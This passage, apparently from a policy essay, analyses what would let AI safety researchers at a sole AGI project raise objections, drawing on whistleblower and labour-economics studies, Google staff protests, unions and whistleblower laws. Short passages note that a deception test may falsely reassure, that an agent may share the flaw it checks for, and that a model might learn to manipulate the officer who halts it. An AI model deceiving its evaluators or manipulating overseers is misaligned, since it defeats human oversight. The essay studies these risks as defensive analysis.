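which gives an *x* of about 307. That is 28 percent of the charges that workers would otherwise have filed. They call the estimate conservative, because if some of the missing complaints had merit, more must be missing.

If 28 percent of complaints had simply vanished, the number of charges in North Carolina should have dropped visibly, but it hardly changed. Dahl and Knepper argue that employers noticed the silence and allowed more harassment, so new serious cases replaced the mild ones that workers no longer reported. They admit that they can't separate the drop in reporting from the rise in harassment, though on their account both begin with workers becoming more reluctant to complain.

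Anonymous searches give some independent support. Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose to 150 percent above their January 2004 level as unemployment peaked in the Great Recession, while the number of formal charges barely changed. But people search for many reasons, and these national figures are dominated by one deep recession.

Workers who have already lost their jobs no longer face the threat of dismissal, so their decisions to file charges should depend less on the job market. Among people who reported neither dismissal nor retaliation, the number of charges fell by nearly 5 percent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. Among everyone else it fell by about 1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 5 percent figure probably best fits a researcher who still has a job to protect. But the benefit cuts produced a different pattern.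 In North Carolina and six states with milder cuts, the share of charges with merit rose by 3.5 percentage points among workers who reported dismissal or retaliation and by 1.6 points among the rest, though the second estimate is very imprecise.

Other checks are also mixed. Charges about other kinds of discrimination barely responded to unemployment, perhaps because employers retaliate less against workers who file them. Workers alleged retaliation in 64 percent of sexual harassment charges and 31 percent of other discrimination charges. When Dahl and Knepper compared states and industries instead of counties, the effect of unemployment was nearly twice as large. Once they also allowed for layoffs, it shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The North Carolina result is stronger, but it comes from one state, which also cut its income taxes soon afterwards. Dahl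 and Knepper argue that the tax cuts should have improved job prospects and so made the effect look smaller than it was.

Outside options also matter for harassment complaints because even successful complainants receive little money. The average payout through the EEOC was about $6,000, whether or not the employer had retaliated, so a worker who loses her job over a complaint has to rely on whatever job she can find next.

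### Paying people to report

The US False Claims Act, by contrast, offers large rewards. A private person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The suit stays secret while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join it. About half of the money recovered since 1986 has come from health care.

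Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. They used three appeals-court rulings that improved whistleblowers' financial prospects, for example by making larger penalties available. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its region, so courts elsewhere served as a comparison. After a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more lawsuits.

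Dey and colleagues found no evidence for critics' fears that rewards attract baseless accusations and tempt employees to go to the authorities before telling their employer. The Department of Justice spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case, which suggests that it took the new cases seriously. It also joined slightly more of them, and slightly more ended in a settlement. The share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem inside the company did not fall.

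A reward can be added to the bargaining model. If a successful report brings an award *a*, she reports if

*s* × (*b* + *a*) > *q* × (*V*<sub>in</sub> − *V*<sub>out</sub> + *h*).

In the invented example with one employer and an angry dismissal, the right-hand side was 18. If one objection in ten succeeds, the employee speaks up only when the safer decision is worth more than 180 to her. An award worth 100 would lower that threshold to 80. An award therefore offsets a poor outside option without improving it.

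Whistleblower awards like those under the False Claims Act would be hard to offer for AI safety, because they come from money the government recovers, and postponing a training run recovers none. A government could pay from a fixed fund, but somebody would have to decide which warnings deserved payment. That would be difficult if a warning led the project to fix a dangerous model, because the disaster that would have proved the warning right would never happen.

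### What happened to the whistleblowers

Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to as many as 1,168 of the employees who sued, using court papers, background checks and profiles on a professional networking site. Most said in their lawsuits that the company had ignored the problem. Only 6 percent said it had opened an internal investigation, and 10 percent said it had tried to cover the problem up. More than a third said the company had fired them, and about one in six described harassment. Only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts of companies they were suing, so they may be exaggerated.

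Their later careers went better than this might suggest. The 89 whistleblowers with usable profiles took about a year on average to find a new job. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while 21 percent were self-employed. By their most recent job, an average of eight years after the lawsuit, 58 percent had a position at least as good as the one they had left. But 35 percent changed industries for their next job, and 42 percent were in a different industry by their most recent one.

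Dey and colleagues measured lost income by matching each whistleblower with a person of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar position at the same firm. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, whistleblowers earned 7.3 to 8.6 percent less than their matches, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The average whistleblower could expect an award of about $140,000, enough to cover the larger loss for about 21 years. Bankruptcies and divorces did not become noticeably more common among whistleblowers.

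These figures probably understate the damage. The income measure is the median for the neighbourhood where a person lives, so someone who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show almost no loss. People who keep up a profile on a networking site may also have done better than others. The $140,000 figure is an average, which a few large settlements could raise well above what most people receive. Still, the study covers far more people than earlier work. The best-known previous estimate, by Dyck and colleagues, came from 17 employees, 82 percent of whom had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

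*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, adds in a summary of the research that ordinary employees bore most of the cost, while middle and senior managers lost little. Managers may have more savings, better contacts or skills that transfer more easily. The study doesn't identify which, and the difference matters for AI researchers. Savings would protect a senior researcher whatever happened to the industry, but contacts and transferable skills protect her only if somebody else wants to hire her. William Greene was a general manager, but that did not protect him once his whole industry was closed to him.

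### The costs of making complaints easier

Protecting whistleblowers may also damage working relationships. Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in a laboratory. One participant played a manager who could embezzle money at a third person's expense, and another played an employee who saw what the manager did and could trigger an investigation. Some employees had immunity or anonymity if they reported, and others had neither. The manager and employee then played a trust game, a standard experiment in which one player can hand money to another, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to return. The results suggest that protection could deter embezzlement but could also reduce cooperation if it makes reporting more likely.

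The participants were not risking their careers, and the finding is conditional, since cooperation need not suffer if protection deters misconduct so well that little is left to report. But the concern applies to AI safety work, which relies on managers sharing bad news early. A manager who expects every doubtful test result to reach a regulator may stop inviting safety researchers to the meetings where staff discuss those results, so researchers who are free to speak up would know of fewer problems to report.

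Legal protection for employees who report problems can also be abused. If the law protects anyone with a reasonable belief that something is wrong, an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report to make dismissal harder. Stricter standards of proof would discourage such reports, but they would also discourage a researcher whose only evidence is one odd test result.

Better outside options can reduce effort even when no one files a complaint. Dahl and Knepper cite research by Lusher and colleagues, who found that supermarket cashiers became less productive when the government extended unemployment benefits during the Great Recession, as Shapiro and Stiglitz would have predicted. Support that helps a safety researcher object would also make it easier for a colleague to work less. This is a reason to tie the support to specific acts, such as filing a safety report,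 though doing so would give opportunists more reason to file one.

### When pay does not follow outside options

The strongest evidence against the whole mechanism seems to be an Austrian study by Jäger and colleagues, which found that higher unemployment benefits barely raised wages. If workers' alternatives matter so little for pay, perhaps they matter little for anything else.

The result may mean that employers do not adjust pay to each worker's alternatives, even though workers care about them. Another possibility is that workers with secure jobs hardly think about unemployment, but then changes in benefits should not affect complaints either. The safety complaints and the North Carolina charges both suggest that benefits do affect complaints, which favours the first explanation.

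On the first reading, the Austrian result implies that silence is more likely at a single project. In the invented example, a researcher whose pay stays the same after the rival employers disappear is in the worst position, with a threshold of 21 instead of 12.

More recent American evidence complicates the Austrian finding. *Unemployment Insurance, Starting Salaries, and Jobs* (Dahl and Knepper, 2026) compares sites of the same firm in different states after North Carolina and six other states permanently cut unemployment benefits in the 2010s. Relative to the same firms' sites elsewhere, starting salaries fell by 5.5 percent in North Carolina and 1.2 percent in the other six states. Advertised pay for the same job at the same firm fell by 3.5 and 3.2 percent, respectively. Employment rose by about one percent, which suggests that pay fell because people were accepting worse offers, not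 because firms needed fewer workers.

Dahl and Knepper count the Austrian research among many studies that found no meaningful effect on wages. They suggest that their own results differ partly because the American cuts were permanent and large, between 30 and 64 percent, and came while the economy was growing. They also point to their focus on new hires, since employers rarely cut the pay of current employees. A single AGI project might likewise offer newcomers less without cutting the pay of its established researchers. The two North Carolina studies are not independent, however, because they examine the same law in the same state. Anything else unusual about North Carolina after 2013 could affect both.

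### How far the findings apply to AI safety researchers

None of these studies tested a change in the number of employers. Equitable Growth, an American research organization, says in its summary of the harassment research that a shortage of alternative employers can make the fear of retaliation worse. That is plausible, but Dahl and Knepper studied unemployment and benefits. A recession lengthens the time between jobs, and a benefit cut leaves workers with less money during that time, but a similar job usually still exists. With a single AGI project, a safety researcher would have no similar job to move to. The effect on the researcher should therefore go in the same direction and be larger, but nobody can calculate how much larger from a change in weekly benefits.

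Pay is another difference. A maximum benefit of $350 a week would mean almost nothing to an AI researcher with a large salary and several years of savings, who could afford to lose her job in a way that a warehouse worker could not. Dahl and Knepper compared industries with above-average and below-average pay, and the estimated effect of unemployment on the quality of harassment complaints was slightly larger in the better-paid ones. Neither estimate is precise enough to distinguish from zero or from the other, so the comparison gives no evidence that good pay removes the effect and little evidence that it doesn't. A well-paid researcher's main losses would be unvested shares and the work itself, which unemployment benefits don't replace.

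The complaints in these studies also concerned known kinds of violation. An inspector can see that a machine has no guard, and an auditor can compare a bill with the treatment a patient received. A safety researcher often only suspects what a model might do, and there may be no rule against the decision she objects to. Her chance of success is therefore probably lower, which makes her more sensitive to what she would lose. Suppose that a complaint about a clear violation succeeds one time in four, and an objection to an uncertain risk one time in ten. If the researcher's threshold rises from 3 to 12, the smallest violation worth reporting rises from 12 to 48, and the smallest uncertain risk worth raising rises from 30 to 120.

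A safety researcher's motives may differ too. She is mostly trying to protect strangers, whereas a harassed worker wants the harassment to stop and a False Claims Act plaintiff can expect money. People who act from conscience may give less weight to what they would lose by speaking up, but they may also find it easier to tell themselves that someone else will do it.

An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, comes closer to her daily work, because firms employed the auditors to measure a danger. But the experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors, not where else they could work.

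Finally, workers in all the American studies complained to an authority outside the firm. OSHA doesn't own the factories it inspects, and False Claims Act suits are brought to recover government money from contractors. If the government ran the only AGI project, a researcher who reported it to a federal agency would be asking one part of her employer to act against another. The agency would have no money to recover, and its officials might want the project to succeed as much as her managers did.

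## How replaceable the researchers are, and what they can do together

A government that owned the only AGI project could suppress a complaint, but it couldn't train a model without people who know how, and there would be no rival laboratories left to hire them from. The project and its researchers would therefore depend on each other. The harder a researcher is to replace, the more this protects her.

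### One buyer and one seller

Economists call a market with a single buyer and a single seller a bilateral monopoly. Where the bargain settles between the two sides' limits depends on their patience and nerve. In the invented example, the researcher won't work for less than the 30 her outside option is worth, and the project won't pay more than the 110 it would lose without her. When rivals existed, the limits were 90 and 110, so it barely mattered how well she bargained. With one employer, equal bargaining power (*β* = 0.5) makes her job worth 70, but a *β* of 0.9 would make it worth 102, slightly more than the 100 she had when companies competed for her.

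Instead of higher pay, she might ask for a three-month delay to a training run. A sole project could grant that more easily than a company in a race, because no domestic rival would overtake it during the delay, though a Chinese one might.

Few researchers are rare enough to bargain like this alone. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade repeats one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but companies still can't find more people with this skill quickly because the doctorates take years. But the investor doubts that any single employee could stop the release of a risky model, because leaders control the training budget and others with similar ideas replace those who resign.

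His argument fits the people who build models better than those who test them. Losing a builder may delay the next model, but losing a safety researcher may speed up its release. Requiring the safety team to sign a safety case before each training run would change that, though much less if managers could choose who signs.

Scarce experts can also lose. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike against the federal government, which employed nearly all the country's civilian controllers. The strike was illegal, and President Reagan dismissed the more than 11,000 who ignored his order to return within 48 hours. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff ran a reduced schedule of flights while the government spent years rebuilding the workforce. It lifted its ban on rehiring the strikers only in 1993. A government that saw AGI as a national security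 matter might also accept a large loss rather than let its researchers decide when training stops.

### When the project can do without her

Suppose the project could easily replace the researcher, so that *M* − *F* falls from 110 to 50. Her job is then worth 40, only 10 more than her outside option. If the project still dismissed three in ten objectors, her threshold for objecting would be 3, the same as when she had rival employers to go to. Being replaceable doesn't in itself make her more afraid to speak, because she has little to lose.

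It does change how managers respond. The project now loses 10 instead of 40 if they dismiss her, so they may do it more readily, and they have less reason to act on what she says. The table compares three researchers at a sole project, each with an outside option of 30. The chances of dismissal and success are invented, like the other figures.

| | Easy to replace | Hard to replace | Nearly indispensable |
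|---|---|---|---|
| What the project would lose without her work (*M* − *F*) | 50 | 110 | 210 |
| Worth of her job | 40 | 70 | 120 |
| Her job rent | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Chance of dismissal for objecting (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Threshold for objecting | 9 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Chance that the objection works (*s*) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Smallest concern worth raising | 450 | 120 | 15 |

The replaceable researcher has a lower threshold for raising concerns than the one who is hard to replace, even though the project dismisses nine in ten objectors like her. She still raises only very serious concerns, because managers act on one objection in fifty. The nearly indispensable researcher has the most to lose but speaks most freely, because the project would lose too much by dismissing her.

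Being replaceable is more dangerous for researchers who keep the salaries they earned when rival labs competed for them. If the project still paid the first researcher her old salary of 100 while her work added only 50, it would save 50 by dismissing her, and an unwelcome objection would give it a convenient excuse. Her threshold would then be 63.

### How much of the research AI does

AI systems are already making some research staff easier to replace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organization. Before June, people worked more hours than the agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

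OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Agents now also provide some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding its sessions for helping others fix their experiments.

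Hours of running time are a poor measure of work done, since an agent can spend all day on something useless. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these numbers suggest. The figures also cover the whole research organization and don't count safety work separately. But OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, and many junior safety staff do well-defined tasks that last a few days. They would probably become replaceable before their managers.

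In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that researchers at the leading AI companies are among the most powerful workers in the world, yet spend their days trying to make themselves unnecessary. If AI systems can do all of AI research, companies will be able to replace their most expensive staff with computer chips, and researchers will lose their power to refuse along with their jobs. Lovely expects this to take longer than the most excited forecasters predict, but urges researchers to use their leverage while they have it.

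Automation would also reduce the number of people who could leak. Suppose that each person who knows of a reckless decision has a 2 percent chance of reporting it to outsiders, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98 percent. If automation cuts the number to ten, the chance is about 18 percent. The real chance would probably be lower, because managers would choose the ten for their loyalty. AI agents might refuse or report in place of the people they replaced, but only if their training made them willing to, and the project would control that training.

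### Who judges the automated work

One reply is that automated safety research still needs people to judge it. OpenAI reports that its staff choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and increasingly limit progress.

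Judging safety research is a good candidate for such work. If an agent writes bad product code, the product breaks and somebody notices, but a bad test for deception may give the same reassuring result as a good test of an honest model. An agent may also share the flaw it is supposed to find, which would make its report on a related model of little use. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full automation safely, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. The few people able to check the work would then resemble the nearly indispensable researcher in the table.

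A shortage of good judges protects the researchers only if the project wants an honest judgement or a rule requires one. Managers who are content with a safety report that looks right can have another agent approve it. Good judges therefore have much more power when an outside body will reject an unchecked report than when the managers are the only readers.

### Why joint threats work, and why they are hard to make

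A safety team can cover for one researcher who leaves, but nobody can cover for the whole team. If the project would lose 40 when one member of a ten-person team left, it might lose 1,000 when all ten did, more than ten times as much, because the remaining staff could no longer produce a safety case. Managers who would readily dismiss one objector would hesitate to dismiss ten. A joint objection can therefore raise *s* and lower *q* for everyone who makes it. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together to get their dismissed chief executive back.

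Joint action faces a free-rider problem, because even researchers who keep quiet benefit from a safer decision. Suppose each signature on a letter adds half a percentage point to the chance that the project postpones a dangerous run, and each of 100 researchers values the postponement at 120. Signing gives a researcher a 5 percent risk of losing a job rent of 40, an expected loss of 2. Her signature gains her only 0.005 × 120, or 0.6, so she doesn't sign. If all 100 signed, the chance of postponement would be 50 percent, and each would gain 60 in expectation for the same expected loss of 2.

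Organizers can reduce the risk of signing a letter by publishing it only when enough people have signed. A researcher who signs then risks little if too few others join, and when the count is close to the target, her signature may decide whether the letter appears. Somebody has to keep the list of names secret until the letter is published, which is hard to do on computers that the employer monitors.

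An employer can also break up a coalition by paying some of its members. Alex Turner, who tried from inside Google DeepMind to stop the company's Pentagon contract, expected this. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he reasons that if several senior people threatened to resign together, the company could offer the most senior a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that resigning could change anything and would stay. Lovely gives an earlier example, which the New York Times reported. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

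Such bonuses would be cheaper at a single project. Suppose a decision disgusts the researcher and makes her job worth 60 less to her. With rivals, the job's value falls from 100 to 40, and the employer needs a bonus of 50 to match her outside option of 90. With one employer, it falls from 70 to 10, and a bonus of 20 matches her outside option of 30.

Turner decided against a large coalition because he judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. AI teams, he reasoned, depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He focused on one of them, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 staff signed a private petition asking Dean to stop any deal that allowed such weapons or mass surveillance. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but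 Google made its deal, and he still works there. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but this is a guess about private conversations. A company can't defeat a plan that relies on one researcher by offering bonuses to the others, but the plan fails if that researcher has different priorities.

### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

Google's staff have protested against military work twice, with opposite results. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract and published principles promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

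In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal by the time it went through, and the total later reached roughly 1,000. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

Current and former staff interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gave several explanations, one of which is that employees fear for their jobs more than they did. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven (and shares the reporter's surname), said that layoffs and the hope of replacing engineers with AI had weakened employees' position. Employees' priorities fit this explanation. In July, union leaders brought Google's executives a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San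 Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The Pentagon letter had drawn less than a quarter as many.

Google had also made it harder to organize. Laura Nolan said that after Maven it shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told the reporter that many colleagues did not know about the new deal because Google never announced it to them. Turner worked around this by posting criticism in a staff discussion channel, noting who responded with a heart symbol, and writing to them privately about his petition. Staff also had reason to fear being fired for protesting, since in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

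Conditions outside the company had changed too. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was doing what everyone did. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered contractors to stop using its products. Google lost one contract by saying no in 2018, but by 2026 it might have lost much of its other government business as well.

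Two protests aren't enough to tell which of these causes mattered most, and the second also drew fewer signatures. Very few people resigned over the 2026 deal. Turner, writing in the summer, knew of only one other, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October over its military contracts. Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, was a plausible next employer for many who objected, so a good outside option doesn't guarantee that people will leave.

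The 2018 protest still had an effect in 2026, when some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner cites. Their worry that the company might back out again grew when Google staff signed the brief supporting Anthropic.

After an employee protest led Google to give up Maven, Palantir took over the work and the Pentagon still got its system. If only one organization were building AGI, nobody else could take over, so a successful joint refusal would stop the work. For the same reason, the government would try much harder to defeat the refusal.

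### Unions

A union can avoid some of the problems that make petitions fail. Members vote in secret, so an employee risks very little by supporting it. A union also lasts beyond the first dispute, so managers who wait for anger to fade will still face it next year.

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to unionize. In May 2026 they asked the company to recognize the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Lovely reported that they had voted to do so, but the company told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionize at that stage. The staff wanted a commitment not to develop technology meant to cause injury, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

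DeepMind declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British public mediation service, according to AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks failed. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company says it has acted in good faith from the start.

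About 1,200 people at DeepMind may soon vote on a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that management worries about losing staff and has made no layoffs in years. Organizers told Steinhorn they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. Liguori's resignation has already had some effect. She published the researchers' employment contract, which bars them for life from criticizing DeepMind, and the company is now looking to amend that clause.

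Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over projects. DeepMind argues that a union may negotiate only about matters such as holidays and hours, and British law does limit compulsory bargaining to those and pay. The company could agree to discuss more, and staff could strike to force it to, but a strike over military contracts might not count as a lawful trade dispute. A safety team that wanted to bargain over a training run would face the same objection.

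The organizers have also considered "research strikes", in which staff avoid work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini but keep making minor updates so that nobody notices. This would suit people with nowhere else to go, because they would keep their jobs. But it would be a bad habit to encourage at a project building dangerous systems. If staff secretly hold back effort, managers can't tell whether a test found no danger because there was none or because nobody looked properly. Staff who openly refuse to endorse a safety case put pressure on managers without making the test results unreliable.

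Refusing to work on one model may not be enough either. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on it fell by 59 percent within a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Managers could shift work in the same way during a strike, so a safety team would have to refuse to approve any comparable model.

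In the United States, a government project could rule out most of this in advance. Federal employees may not strike. The president may also exclude agencies from collective bargaining on national security grounds, and President Trump used that power to exclude large parts of the federal government in 2025. A private company running the project under contract would have fewer such powers unless Congress gave it more.

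Baseball players, who also faced what amounted to a single employer, ended the reserve clause through arbitration. The outfielder Curt Flood challenged the clause in court with his union's support, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1972. But in 1970 the union had won an agreement that an impartial arbitrator would settle disputes over players' contracts, and in 1975 that arbitrator freed two pitchers who had played a season without signing new ones. Safety researchers could bargain for a similar arbitrator to review dismissals. Managers might concede that more easily than a veto over training runs, and it would lower *q* for anyone who objected, no matter how easy she was to replace.

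## Guaranteed outside posts and portable funding

An arbitrator who reviews dismissals would lower *q*, the chance that a researcher loses her job for objecting. Whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger, have the same aim. A guaranteed post elsewhere instead reduces what she loses if she is dismissed, because she knows in advance where she will go.

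### What the law offers now

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the most specific law so far. Its staff protections are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code. A company that trains frontier models may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over her dismissal has to show only that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

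She can also ask a judge for an order that protects her while the case goes on, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This may be the most valuable part of the law for someone whose knowledge of current models is out of date within months. But the order can't stop a company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct, which is the reason OpenAI gives for its October dismissals.

The research institute LawAI lists other gaps in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, whereas New York's general law covers serious harm to one person. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a court may have to decide who that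 includes. Contractors are not covered, although companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which a company counts as a large developer. LawAI concedes that a lawsuit by the dismissed employee might deter a company more.

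The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people than California's law. It covers contractors, job applicants, former staff and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of a report. LawAI notes that the Californian law leaves out family members, even though many couples in the Bay Area both work in AI. If both partners worked for the only AGI project, a manager could threaten two careers over one report. The directive also forbids retaliation through bad references and industry-wide blacklisting, and it protects people who go to the press when there is an imminent danger to the public. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it does not override national rules on classified information, so it would do little to help someone inside a secret state project.

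American federal law protects government employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but no general statute does the same for private employees. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend that protection to employees of AI companies. The bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors, one of whom, Senator Chris Coons (2025), says it covers former as well as current staff. Under the House version, reproduced on congress.wiki, a successful complainant would get her old job back at the seniority she would have reached, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other harm. In June 2026, Coons and Senator Chuck Grassley offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

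The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises insiders, supports the bill but wants it strengthened. In *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), it praises the bill for requiring only a reasonable belief and for stopping companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, find three gaps. The bills help people only after they have spoken. They leave out unpaid outside testers, whom a company can punish by cutting off their access to its models. They also don't clearly cover the cancellation of shares, which Daniel Kokotajlo was threatened with at OpenAI. Meanwhile, Congress can do little more than ask companies to protect whistleblowers, as twenty House Democrats did in a letter to Sam Altman in late October, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a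 slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Why getting the job back helps little

Most workers who win a retaliation case do not need their old job, because they have found another one. In *Promises to Keep* (1983), the legal scholar Paul Weiler reviewed what happened to American workers who were illegally fired during union campaigns. Fewer than half took their jobs back, since returning to a hostile employer is unpleasant and they had alternatives. Most of those who did return left within a couple of years.

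If only one project did frontier work, a safety researcher who won a case over her dismissal would have to go back to the managers who had dismissed her or give up her speciality. Although a court can restore her title, salary and seniority, it can't easily make managers invite her to meetings about bad test results or give her access to the most important models.

Suppose that, in the invented example with one employer and renegotiated pay, her job is worth 70 before the dispute and 45 after a court reinstates her. If she has an even chance of winning, the expected value of being dismissed rises from 30 to 37.5, and the threshold for objecting falls from 12 to 9.75. If winning also brings double back pay worth 20 to her, the threshold falls to 6.75, a slightly larger drop than reinstatement produces.

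Retaliation is harder to prove than the statutes suggest. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They write that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that colleagues still at the company notice. A law that puts the burden of proof on the employer helps, but the employer still holds most of the documents.

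If the federal government ran the project, it would also write the rules that protect critics and appoint the officials who apply them. The president can exclude intelligence agencies from the main whistleblower statute, and a project handling such secrets might well sit inside one. The board that hears federal workers' appeals could not decide cases for about six months in 2025 because President Trump's removal of a member left it without a quorum. Under the Egan ruling, the board also cannot review the merits of revoking a clearance, which is probably how a project would get rid of a critic. A bill announced by Senator Adam Schiff (2026) would let Defense Department personnel report misuse of AI and safety violations anonymously, but it would not require anyone else to hire them.

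### Dissent channels in a government-run project

Hastings-Woodhouse would add procedures inside the project. Several American agencies already have dissent channels, through which staff can take policy disagreements past their managers to more senior officials or a review panel. Some of these channels only report disagreements to leaders, who need not act on them. She wants a channel that must resolve disagreements, because disputes about dangerous models are technical and evidence can often settle them.

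Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American agency that oversees nuclear power plants. An employee there who thinks a safety decision is wrong can take the matter to a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal its decision. In an AGI project, members of the internal audit team could serve on the panel. Contractors would have the same right to bring a case as government staff. Fear of retaliation has kept people from using existing channels, so a surrogate would argue the case for anyone who wanted to remain anonymous.

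A surrogate protects someone only if many people could have raised the objection. If four researchers saw a test result, their manager can guess which of them complained. LawAI has the same worry about the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide. Developers could probably work out who had used it, particularly if they opened it to only a few people, and the law does not explicitly stop them from trying.

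Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any technical staff member, even a junior one, stop a training run. A researcher who suspected an extreme and imminent danger would contact a single duty officer, who would carry out the halt. The officer would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the project's board. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord that stops production. She admits that a saboteur could misuse the power. As an alternative, she suggests letting staff request a pause, which the risk team would have to consider quickly.

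This would help a researcher more than the right to file a complaint. Her objection would take effect at once, so *s* would be close to 1 for a short delay. But the same managers would decide her next assignment the following week, and a few false alarms could give them a reason to call her unreliable.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants whistleblower protection for people who use the channels, and she doubts that current law provides it. The federal Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints of retaliation against government workers, has called it "untested" whether the statutes cover someone who uses a dissent channel. Contractors have been protected since 2013 if they report a substantial and specific danger, but the timing and likelihood of AI risks are hard to establish in advance. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a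 catastrophe less likely. That wording would cover the researcher with one odd test result, but it would also cover a great many other disclosures, and a project worried about spies would probably resist it.

### Jobs that people can go back to

A return right changes what happens to someone who leaves the project, without restricting the project's conduct. Governments and universities have offered such rights for decades, usually to encourage people to take temporary work elsewhere.

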